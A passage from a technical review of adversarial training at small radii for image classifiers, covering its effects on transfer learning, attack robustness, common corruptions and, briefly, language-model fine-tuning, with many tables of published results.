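The right-hand column favors adversarial training, because it compares the best of 27 networks with the best of three and doesn't use fresh seeds. Even so, the gains on the ten other datasets fall by half or more, while the CIFAR gains hardly change. The remaining gains on those ten datasets could be due to luck in selecting the best network.

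Salman and colleagues also report that adversarially trained networks transfer better as they get wider, while standard ones level off or get worse. On CIFAR-100 with fixed features, the standard networks improve from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to WRN-50-2, and only WRN-50-4 breaks the trend. Earlier work by other researchers found that width hurts transfer, which gives the claim some independent support. Training a new standard WRN-50-4 with the adversarial training code and ε set to zero, then repeating the transfer, could settle the question.

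### Why CIFAR prefers large radii

Salman and colleagues report a best radius of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and at least ten times smaller for most other datasets. They suggest that the best radius depends on a dataset's granularity, meaning how fine the differences between its classes are.

In their example dataset, one pixel is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and all other pixels are 0. A standard network's features should separate the classes perfectly however small δ is. A network trained at radius ε has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε, so if δ is below ε, its features may be nearly identical for both classes. With δ = 0.5, a network trained at 0.05 could still separate the classes, but one trained at 1 might not.

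Resolution affects granularity because every image is enlarged to ImageNet size before transfer. Each pixel of a 32×32 image becomes a block of about 7×7 pixels, so the L2 distance between two images grows about sevenfold. CIFAR classes are therefore far apart, and a network can be insensitive to fairly large perturbations and still separate them.

To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32×32, scaled them back up and repeated the transfer. The table gives the radius at which ResNet-50 was most accurate.

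| Dataset | Fixed-feature, original | Fixed-feature, shrunk | Full-network, original | Full-network, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Birdsnap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Caltech-101 | 1 | 3 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DTD | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Flowers | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
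| Food | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pets | 0.03 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| SUN397 | 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Shrinking the images raised the best radius on all ten of the other datasets, with both kinds of transfer. Some of the individual best radii are uncertain, because accuracy at neighbouring radii often differs by only a tenth of a point, but ten shifts in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

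Shrinking the images removes fine differences between classes, but it also makes the images blurry, and standard features may simply work poorly on blurry images. On Pets, shrinking the images cut the standard ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy from 90.92% to 53.98%, while the accuracy of the network trained at radius 1 fell only from 87.84% to 70.16%. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy and don't treat the result as conclusive. Lowering the contrast of sharp images would be a useful test, because it brings classes closer together without blurring anything. If granularity is the reason, the best radius should fall as contrast is lowered.

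On CIFAR, L-infinity and L2 training seem to give similar transfer accuracy when they lower ImageNet accuracy by the same amount. L-infinity training at a radius of 0.5/255 raised ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.57% to 72.89%. This radius lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as an L2 radius of 0.35 to 0.4, where interpolating between the L2 results gives a CIFAR-100 accuracy of about 72.4% to 73.0%. With full-network transfer, the same L-infinity radius raised accuracy much less, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10.

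### Accuracy and robustness as separate effects

Standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, so adversarial training could hurt transfer by lowering that accuracy. Salman and colleagues propose that robustness has a separate effect from accuracy. Under their hypothesis, a more accurate network transfers better at a given radius, and a more robust one transfers better at a given accuracy.

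Among six architectures adversarially trained at a radius of 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning the full network, compared with 79% among the same architectures with standard training.

If both effects are real, a small radius could be a good compromise, because it adds a little robustness and loses almost no accuracy. This works only if the effect of robustness on transfer is large enough to detect at radii of 0.01 to 0.1. For the three narrower networks, it is detectable on CIFAR and hardly anywhere else.

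Results from the six architectures also show that a large radius can hurt transfer to datasets with sharper images. At a radius of 3, DenseNet-161 gained 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 but lost 1.9 on Caltech-256 and 2.7 on Pets. ShuffleNet, a much smaller network, gained 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 6.6 on Caltech-256.

### Few training examples

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, independently reached a similar conclusion, though none of their radii were very small. They used MadryLab's ImageNet ResNet-50s, one with standard training and the others trained adversarially at an L2 radius of 3 and L-infinity radii of 4/255 and 8/255. They tested transfer to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). All six datasets contain small images, so under the granularity hypothesis, models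 trained at large radii should transfer better to them.

The study's main contribution was to vary the number of training images in the target dataset, with up to 20 seeds per setting. The table gives the accuracy of the network trained at an L2 radius of 3 minus that of the standard network, in percentage points. For both networks, the researchers retrained the last layer and the three blocks of layers before it.

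| Dataset | 100 images | 800 images | 3,200 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.4 | +4.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.6 | +6.1 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| SVHN | +14.4 | +22.0 | +11.2 | +0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.7 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| KMNIST | +17.5 | +16.7 | +8.3 | +0.3 |
| MNIST | +15.1 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |

The benefit is large with a few hundred or a few thousand images but nearly disappears with the full dataset, though the full-dataset results come from single runs. With that much data, transfer itself helps little on some of these tasks. For example, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on all of SVHN reached 96.53%, compared with 96.02% for the best transferred network.

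This may partly explain why fixed-feature transfer benefits more than full-network transfer in Salman and colleagues' results. Fitting only the last layer keeps the features learned on ImageNet, whereas training the full network on a large dataset can replace poor features with better ones. No published experiment seems to combine Utrera and colleagues' small training subsets with radii of 0.1 or below, the setting where a weakly trained network might be most likely to show a visible gain.

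A larger radius did not always improve transfer. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, the network trained at 4/255 reached 79.51%, compared with 78.49% for the standard network and 76.06% for the one trained at 8/255. Utrera and colleagues suggest that CIFAR resembles ImageNet enough to benefit from low-level features that a large perturbation would destroy.

Shafahi and colleagues had found that a ResNet-50 trained at an L-infinity radius of 5/255 transferred to CIFAR slightly worse than a standard one. It scored 88.33% against 90.49% on CIFAR-10, and 68.88% against 72.84% on CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the choice of norm and radius explains this result. But their own network trained at 4/255 beat the standard one on both datasets, and so did Salman and colleagues', by 15 and 22 points with fixed features. Shafahi and colleagues' stronger standard baseline is at least as likely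 an explanation. Against that baseline, Salman and colleagues' best ResNet-50 would gain about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, instead of 15 and 21. The two studies' procedures differ too much for this to be a proper estimate, but it suggests that the size of the fixed-feature gain depends on how well the standard network is set up.

### Shapes instead of textures

Utrera and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks transfer better because the training makes them rely more on shape and less on texture. Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which may not carry over between datasets as well as shape does.

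They tested this with Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces each photograph's textures with those of a painting but keeps its shapes. Without further training, the network trained at an L2 radius of 3 classified 20.1% of these images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the standard network. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. They also transferred both networks to altered versions of Caltech-101. The adversarially trained network reached 83.7% accuracy on images reduced to 32×32, compared with 79.1% for the standard network, and 85.3% compared with 80.7% on images with their highest frequencies removed.

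On the original Caltech-101 images, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained at the same radius scored 1.6 points lower than the standard one under full-network transfer. Features that ignore texture seem to help when the new images have little texture and hurt when they have a lot. This explanation fits the 32×32 results as well as granularity does. It also gives little reason to expect a radius of 0.05 to affect transfer much, because training at that radius probably leaves most of a network's use of texture intact, though neither group measured this.

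A preference for shape may not fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Networks trained on Stylized ImageNet also rely less on texture, but Salman and colleagues found that they transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every dataset tested.

After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, Utrera and colleagues also identified the training images that most influenced each prediction. The most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the standard one. The two networks' accuracies differed by only about 4 points, so the adversarially trained network seems to group images by class in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

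### Object detection

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s as the starting point for systems that locate objects in images, either with boxes (object detection) or with exact outlines (instance segmentation). They used the default settings of Detectron2, a standard software library, on the PASCAL VOC dataset and the larger COCO dataset.

The best adversarially trained network beat the standard one on every task. The VOC result compares the best of twelve networks with a single baseline. The COCO result averages four full runs each of the baseline and the three networks that did best when all were trained on a shorter schedule. Selection favors the adversarially trained networks in both cases, and unlike the classification experiments, these had no separate set of seeds.

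The baseline was also not the strongest available. Detectron2's settings suit a slightly different version of ResNet-50, which performs better in that library than the one Salman and colleagues used. Their best adversarially trained networks still beat published results for that version, except in object detection on COCO, where the older baseline led by 0.07 points of average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy. The detection gains therefore look real but small, and they don't isolate the effect of very small radii.

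### What theory predicts for small radii

*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analysed a linear version of the problem, with many two-class source tasks whose informative directions all lie in one small subspace. The learner estimates that subspace from the source tasks, then needs only a few examples to learn a new task within it.

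For each source task, let u be the training-set average of label times input. Under an L2 attack of radius ε, training chooses weights β of length at most 1 to minimise

> −β·u + ε‖β‖

If u is longer than ε, the best β has length 1 and points along u, as in standard training. If u is shorter than ε, the best β is zero and the task contributes nothing. Adversarial training therefore keeps only the tasks with a strong signal.

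Suppose u has length 5 in one task and length 1 in another, and random error shifts each sideways by 0.3. The direction of u is off by about 3 degrees in the first task and about 17 in the second. Standard training weights both tasks equally when estimating the shared subspace. A radius of 2 removes the weaker task, which improves the estimate if enough strong tasks remain to cover the subspace. A radius of 0.05 removes neither task, so the features are identical to those from standard training.

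Deng and colleagues prove a gain only for radii between the signal strengths of the weak tasks and those of the strong ones. They show that adversarial training can't improve the representation if all tasks have similar signal strength and there is no other special structure. Under L2 attacks, this theory therefore predicts no effect below a threshold, much like the linear regression results for clean accuracy.

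The L-infinity case is more favourable to small radii. As in the model of weak features, ε acts as a cut-off on each entry of u, which removes inputs that carry only noise. If few inputs are informative, this helps once ε exceeds a constant times √(log p / n), where p is the number of inputs and n the number of examples per task. The required radius is therefore positive but shrinks with more data. When p and n are both 10,000, the square root is about 0.03 in units of the noise.

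Their experiments replicate the CIFAR gains at a moderate radius. For networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet, adversarial training at an L2 radius of 1 raised fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%. When they also trained on the remaining images, labelled by a standard network, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 87.8%. The benefit didn't shrink much with more source data, so a small source dataset doesn't fully explain it.

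*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better (2022)* argues instead that adversarial training helps transfer because it regularises the network, and that robustness itself does not necessarily help. A result from Utrera and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained an ImageNet network on images with random Gaussian noise, under the same L2 limit of 3, and it transferred better than the standard network on all six datasets. Its gains were smaller than those of the adversarially trained networks, but its ImageNet accuracy was 74.02%, only 2 points below standard training, while adversarial training at that radius lowered accuracy by 18 points.

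If regularisation is the cause, the effect should fade smoothly as the radius ε approaches zero, because the gradient penalty is proportional to ε. The three narrower networks broadly follow that pattern on CIFAR. A jump of 15 points at a radius of 0.01 doesn't fit, which is another reason to suspect the WRN-50-4 baseline.

### Vision transformers and image–text encoders

Most networks that people adapt today are vision transformers, modern convolutional networks, or image encoders trained on image-caption pairs, such as CLIP. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adversarial pretraining at very small radii improves transfer for any of these. The closest evidence is a small gain that Herrmann and colleagues got from co-training a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, at the much larger radius of 4/255.

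Recent work has focused instead on applying adversarial training while fine-tuning a standard network. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two standard transformers, ViT and Swin, on five datasets at L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 9/255. Compared with standard fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell by up to 14% even at 1/255, and by at least 10% at 4/255. The drop was largest on datasets with very similar classes, such as aircraft models.

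The attack seems to delay learning of the new task. Standard fine-tuning raises accuracy from the first epoch. At a radius of 4/255, accuracy stayed near chance for about the first 10 of 50 epochs on Caltech-256, the first 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 90%).

Ngnawé and colleagues responded with epsilon-scheduling, which keeps the radius at zero for the first 12 epochs of fine-tuning, increases it linearly until epoch 37 and then holds it at its target. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for a target of 4/255, with a fixed radius and with the schedule. The last two networks are CLIP image encoders.

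| Pretrained network | Aircraft, fixed | Aircraft, scheduled | Cars, fixed | Cars, scheduled | Caltech-256, fixed | Caltech-256, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.4 | 58.6 | 12.7 | 73.4 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
| Swin | 7.7 | 73.8 | 60.2 | 84.7 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 88.9 | 83.3 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 53.1 | 4.2 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 5.0 | 69.8 | 4.9 | 86.7 | 31.9 | 74.8 |
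| CLIP ConvNeXt | 3.1 | 81.7 | 2.8 | 90.9 | 61.8 | 81.2 |

The order of the radii matters. Raising the radius steadily throughout fine-tuning worked almost as well as the schedule. Drawing a random radius for each epoch often failed on the harder datasets, probably because large perturbations then occur early. Switching suddenly from zero to the full radius usually caused accuracy to collapse without recovering. A small radius at the start of fine-tuning is therefore useful mainly as preparation for a larger one.

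They also repeated the experiment with adversarially pretrained versions of four of these architectures. After adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed radius of 4/255, these models had clean accuracy of 63% to 78% on Aircraft, compared with 6% to 8% for the models with standard pretraining. With the schedule, the gap on Aircraft shrank to between 2 and 13 points, and on Caltech-256 it reversed for three of the four architectures. ConvNeXt, for example, reached 89.4% on Caltech-256 from standard pretraining and 87.9% from adversarial pretraining.

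## What robustness does a small radius give?

A network's robustness depends on the radius used in training and the radius used in the attack. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues varied both in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each L-infinity radius from 1/255 to 12/255, using only adversarial images, and attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of these networks.

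| Training radius | Clean, first version | Clean, second version | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.58 | 85.58 | 18.15 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 88.25 | 92.25 | 71.84 | 41.50 | 7.74 |
| 2/255 | 88.79 | 91.79 | 77.85 | 56.39 | 19.37 |
| 4/255 | 88.09 | 89.09 | 79.08 | 65.46 | 36.20 |
| 8/255 | 84.63 | 83.63 | 76.69 | 68.50 | 48.77 |
| 12/255 | 83.50 | 76.50 | 71.01 | 65.20 | 52.53 |

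The network trained at 2/255 did slightly better than the one trained at 8/255 against attacks of 2/255. But it was 12 points less accurate against attacks of 4/255, and less than half as accurate against attacks of 8/255.

The table has two columns for clean accuracy because the paper's appendix gives two sets of figures. The two sets match after the decimal point but differ by whole percentage points at several radii, so at least one contains errors. The second set is more believable because it is close to the clean accuracies Hou and Liu measured at the same radii. Under the first set, the network trained at 1/255 would also classify artificially brightened images (90.6%) more accurately than unaltered ones (88.25%).

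How to read the results depends on which set of clean accuracies is correct. Sridhar and colleagues were surprised that the network trained at the largest radius isn't the best against every attack, since they took all the networks to have a clean accuracy of around 85%. If the second set is right, the network trained at 12/255 has a clean accuracy of 76.5%, and an attack can only lower that.

In the second set, at an attack radius of 2/255, the network trained at 2/255 misclassifies 8.2% of images before any attack and another 13.9% only under attack. For the network trained at 8/255, these figures are 16.4% and 6.9%. Training at the larger radius halves the errors the attack adds but doubles the errors on clean images, so the total error rates are close, at 22.1% and 23.3%.

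In both versions, several adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than the standard one, but this isn't evidence that adversarial training raises clean accuracy, because the standard network trained for only 50 epochs and the others for 200. The learning rate first dropped at epoch 75, so the standard run ended before the point where accuracy usually jumps.

### One network for many attack sizes

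PGD can miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that need no tuning, gives a more reliable estimate. Hou and Liu ran it on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s. The last row of the table shows a single network that they built to use in place of a separate network for each radius.

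| Training radius | AutoAttack at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 83.65 | 71.31 | 41.12 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 82.85 | 75.03 | 51.65 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |
| All of these radii, one network | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 |

The single network takes the attack radius ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the image features, and the main network then uses

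> (1 + Γ(ε)) × feature + B(ε)

in place of the original feature. This adds 4.6% more parameters. During training, ε is zero about 43% of the time and otherwise takes one of the four other values with equal probability. The method therefore resembles co-training with a few separate parameters, except that the parameters vary smoothly with the radius.

With ε set to zero, this network has a clean accuracy of 93.85%, 1.2 points below standard training and 9.8 above adversarial training at 8/255. Hou and Liu state that it also matches or beats the specialised networks under every attack they tried. Their PGD results on CIFAR-10 support this, but their AutoAttack results support it only at 1/255. Under AutoAttack at 2, 4 and 8/255, the network trails the one specialised for that radius by 1.1, 1.4 and 6.0 points. With the larger WRN-28-10, the gaps are 1.5, 10.3 and 13.0 points.

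These figures also assume that the defender knows the size of the attack, which is rarely true. With ε set to zero, accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 is 11.68%. Always keeping ε at 8/255 gives 87.44% accuracy on clean images, compared with the specialist's 84.07%, but at that setting the network scores 6 points below the specialist under AutoAttack. A single network can therefore cover several attack sizes reasonably well, but the defender still has to choose a radius.

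### Noise, blur, weather and compression

Most image damage comes from ordinary causes rather than attackers. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. Corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured accuracy on corrupted images for ResNet-18s trained only on adversarial images at a range of radii. Standard training gave about 74.5%, adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%.

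The L2 results go down to much smaller radii. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all 15 corruptions and individually for five of them.

| L2 radius | All 15 | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 47.1 | 79.3 | 56.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.0 | 62.7 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 72.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
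| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Training with a radius of 0.01, or about 0.05 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly, raised the average by 3.6 points. The average then rose steadily to a peak at 0.1, so the gain doesn't look like it came from one unlucky baseline run. At the conventional radius of 0.5, the gain had fallen by about half. Clean accuracy at 0.1 was 93.6%, a loss of 1.5 points.

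Kireev and colleagues chose the best radius using the same corruptions they report results on, which could inflate those results. To check this, they also chose the radius using four other corruptions, and on CIFAR-10 they got the same one.

Sridhar and colleagues found the same peak with 19 corruptions. Their ResNet-18 averaged 81.8% accuracy at a training radius of 1/255, 82.0% at 2/255, 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. A WRN-28-10 did best at 2/255, the smallest radius they tried for it. The ResNet-18's gain over standard training was 16 points, twice the gain in the earlier study, mostly because their baseline was undertrained and averaged 66.0%.

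### A much smaller gain on larger images

Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, because sweeping over radii on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. Corruption accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with the best L-infinity radius and to 48.4% with the best L2 radius. Clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 86.5% and 86.3%, respectively.

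Each of these gains is the best from several radii, so the L-infinity gain of 0.2 points is probably noise. The L2 gain of 0.9 points depended on the severity of the corruption. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the mildest corruptions and raised it by 2.5 points on the most severe. The same L2 network did no better than the standard one on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and did slightly worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

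A better training recipe also shrinks the benefit, as it did for clean accuracy. AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of each image, beat adversarial training on both measures on CIFAR-10, with about 87% corruption accuracy and 95.0% clean accuracy. Adding L2 adversarial training to AugMix raised corruption accuracy to 88.3%, but adding it to a stronger version of AugMix, which also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the copies, raised corruption accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.0%.

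### How a tiny ball can protect against large corruptions

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are far larger than the perturbations used in training. The average L2 distance between an image and its corrupted copy ranges from 0.43 for mild defocus blur to 12.95 for severe brightening, or roughly 4 to 130 times the best training radius of 0.1.

A short calculation shows why this can still work for random noise. Suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary lies 0.1 away from an image. An attacker can cross it with a perturbation just over 0.1 long, aimed straight at the boundary. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and typically only about 1/55 of its length falls along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Noise of length 5.5 therefore moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.1, and the image crosses in roughly one case in six. If the boundary were only 0.02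 away, the same noise would push the image across about 42% of the time. The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, so moving the boundary by less than 0.1 can greatly change how often such noise pushes an image across it.

This argument doesn't apply directly to blur or compression, whose changes aren't random. At a radius of 0.1, though, the three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C accounted for two thirds of the total improvement. Average accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose from 80.1% to 83.8%.

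Sridhar and colleagues offer another explanation for the peak at small radii. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so a corruption does the most harm when it pushes a unit's input across zero. They found that the average input to the last ReLU layer was further from zero in networks trained at small radii. This is a correlation across a few networks, and they didn't intervene to test it.

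### Training on Gaussian noise instead

If the main benefit is resistance to noise, training on noisy images might be a simpler way to get it. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on noisy images and with a direct penalty on the input gradient, tuning the strength of each method. The averages below, in percent, come from their results for individual corruptions.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Three kinds of noise | Other 12 corruptions | All 15 |
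|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 52.9 | 80.1 | 74.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 69.6 | 80.5 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 83.4 |

Training with noise added to every image made the model more robust only to noise. It did slightly worse on the other 12 corruptions than a model with standard training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to σ-overfitting, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that is 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77. Training lowers the average loss on a thin shell at that distance from each image but does not constrain the loss inside the shell.

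A network trained with noise of strength σ = 0.05 on every image did worse on images with less noise. On 1,000 test images with different strengths of added noise, its loss was lowest at a strength just under 0.05 and rose in both directions. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it minimises the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each image, including at the clean image itself.

Adding noise to only half of the training images mostly fixes σ-overfitting, and it raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training scored lower, but the test includes Gaussian noise, which unfairly favors noise training. The two methods tie on the 12 corruptions that aren't noise. Adversarial training is also slightly more accurate on clean images and doesn't need them mixed into training. On ImageNet-100, though, adding noise to half the images raised corruption accuracy by 7.7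 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8, while adversarial training barely changed either.

The gradient penalty result is more puzzling because adversarial training is approximately a gradient penalty when the radius is small enough. Yet the best penalty gave less than half of adversarial training's gain, and almost none of it on corruptions other than noise. A radius of 0.1 may already be too large for the approximation to hold.

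### Fog and low contrast

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on some corruptions. At an L2 radius of 0.01, accuracy was already 1.8 points lower on fog and 4.1 points lower on low contrast. At 0.1 the losses were 11.0 and 12.9 points, and they kept growing with the radius. Accuracy on brightened images also fell slightly. Kireev and colleagues report that adversarial training helps in every category of corruption, but when the corruptions are grouped in the usual way, the loss on fog is large enough to lower the weather average from 86.3% to 85.8%.

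Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between pixel values. Robust networks may do worse on such images because they miss fine differences, as the granularity hypothesis proposes for transfer. This would explain why the losses begin at the smallest radius and never reverse, but Kireev and colleagues, who report the pattern, did not test a cause. Including clean images in training seems to help with fog, since AdvProp lost only 0.3 points there.

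The choice of radius should therefore depend on the corruptions expected in use. The best L2 radius was zero for fog, 0.05 for frost, and 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Rusak, Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020). On the ImageNet-C corruption benchmark, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for a standard one. For ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Scores fell most on the fog and contrast corruptions.

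The study used adversarially trained networks that other research groups had built to withstand attacks. In one test, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, against 75.2% for the standard network. That is close to the 62.4% of MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, which suggests a radius of about the conventional size. A network that loses 15 points on clean images will probably lose accuracy on corrupted ones too. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies generally tested public models like these without adjusting the radius.

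In the CIFAR-10 sweep, corruption accuracy at 8/255 was 0.7 points below standard training, so a researcher who tested only that radius would have concluded that adversarial training doesn't help. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the newer one doesn't overturn the older one's ImageNet result, because its gains there were small and it used a tenth of the classes. Researchers could test small radii on the full ImageNet-C without new training by using Salman and colleagues' public networks, which were trained at L2 radii from 0.01 up.

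Rusak and colleagues also provide a demanding baseline for such a test. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise on half of the images, which raised accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Choosing between a small radius and a standard one

In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, the ResNet-18 trained at radius 1/255 is more accurate than the one trained at 8/255 by 9.0 points on clean images, 9.3 points against AutoAttack at 1/255, and 3.2 points at 2/255. It is less accurate by 15.9 points at 4/255 and 24.2 points at 8/255. Interpolating between these figures gives equal accuracy at an attack radius of about 2.3/255. For WRN-28-10, the equivalent radius is about 1.8/255.

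If an attacker alters some of the images by up to 8/255 and leaves the rest alone, the network trained at 1/255 gets more images right overall than the one trained at 8/255, as long as the altered share is below about 27%. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a security system that a single mistake can defeat, because an attacker can keep sending altered images until one works. For such a system, the 1/255 network's 7% accuracy under attack is close to no defence, and the 8/255 network's 31% isn't a strong one.

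The choice is easier for corrupted images, because in Kireev and colleagues' experiments training at 1/255 gave higher clean accuracy than training at 8/255 and 8.9 points more accuracy on corrupted images. Compared with standard training, training at 1/255 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on clean images and raises it by about 8 on corrupted ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than roughly 18% of images are corrupted in the ways that CIFAR-10-C covers. AugMix is a better starting point for users who can add it.

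A larger radius does help in one way on corrupted images, by making the network's confidence more realistic. On CIFAR-10-C, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 16.6% with standard training to 10.8% at 1/255, and it tended to keep falling at larger radii. On clean images, training at 1/255 raised the calibration error slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9%.

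Training at small radii also takes less compute. Kireev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks at small radii in 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training. At 8/255 they switched to ten PGD steps to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Ten steps require more than five times as many passes through the network per weight update as one step.

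## Do the gains hold for text, graphs, sound and medical images?

Nearly all the measurements so far come from images, mostly photographs. Researchers have also tried weak adversarial training on text, graphs, bird recordings and medical scans, and they report gains on all but the scans. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack changes those numbers. In a graph, the attack changes the numbers that describe each node. A radius for text or graphs therefore means something different from a radius for images, which limits changes to pixel values.

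The scale of an embedding depends on the model, and it can change during training. If a network doubles the size of its embeddings, a perturbation of fixed length becomes half as large relative to them. A radius of 0.1 in one language model therefore can't be compared with 0.1 in another, or with an L2 radius of 0.1 on ImageNet. A study can still test whether accuracy rises at small radii and falls at larger ones, but few of these studies report enough radii to tell.

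### FreeLB: perturbing word embeddings

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, added adversarial perturbations while fine-tuning pretrained language models. They limited the L2 length of the change to all the embeddings in an input together. Ordinary PGD takes several steps and trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB trains on every point along the way:

> minimise over θ: average of [ (1/K) × sum over t = 0 to K − 1 of L(θ, x + δₜ, y) ]

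Here x is the list of embeddings, δ₀ is random noise with a typical length of 0.58ε, and δₜ is the perturbation after t attack steps. The extra training points take almost no more compute, because the backward pass used for the attack can also give the gradient for the weights. None of the training signal comes from unaltered sentences, and with K = 2, the setting for half of the tasks below, half of it comes from embeddings with only random noise added.

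The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 356 million parameters, on the development sets of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Scores on CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies in percent. The FreeLB scores are medians of five runs. The baseline scores are also medians of five runs, except on QNLI, QQP and MNLI, where they are RoBERTa's published scores.

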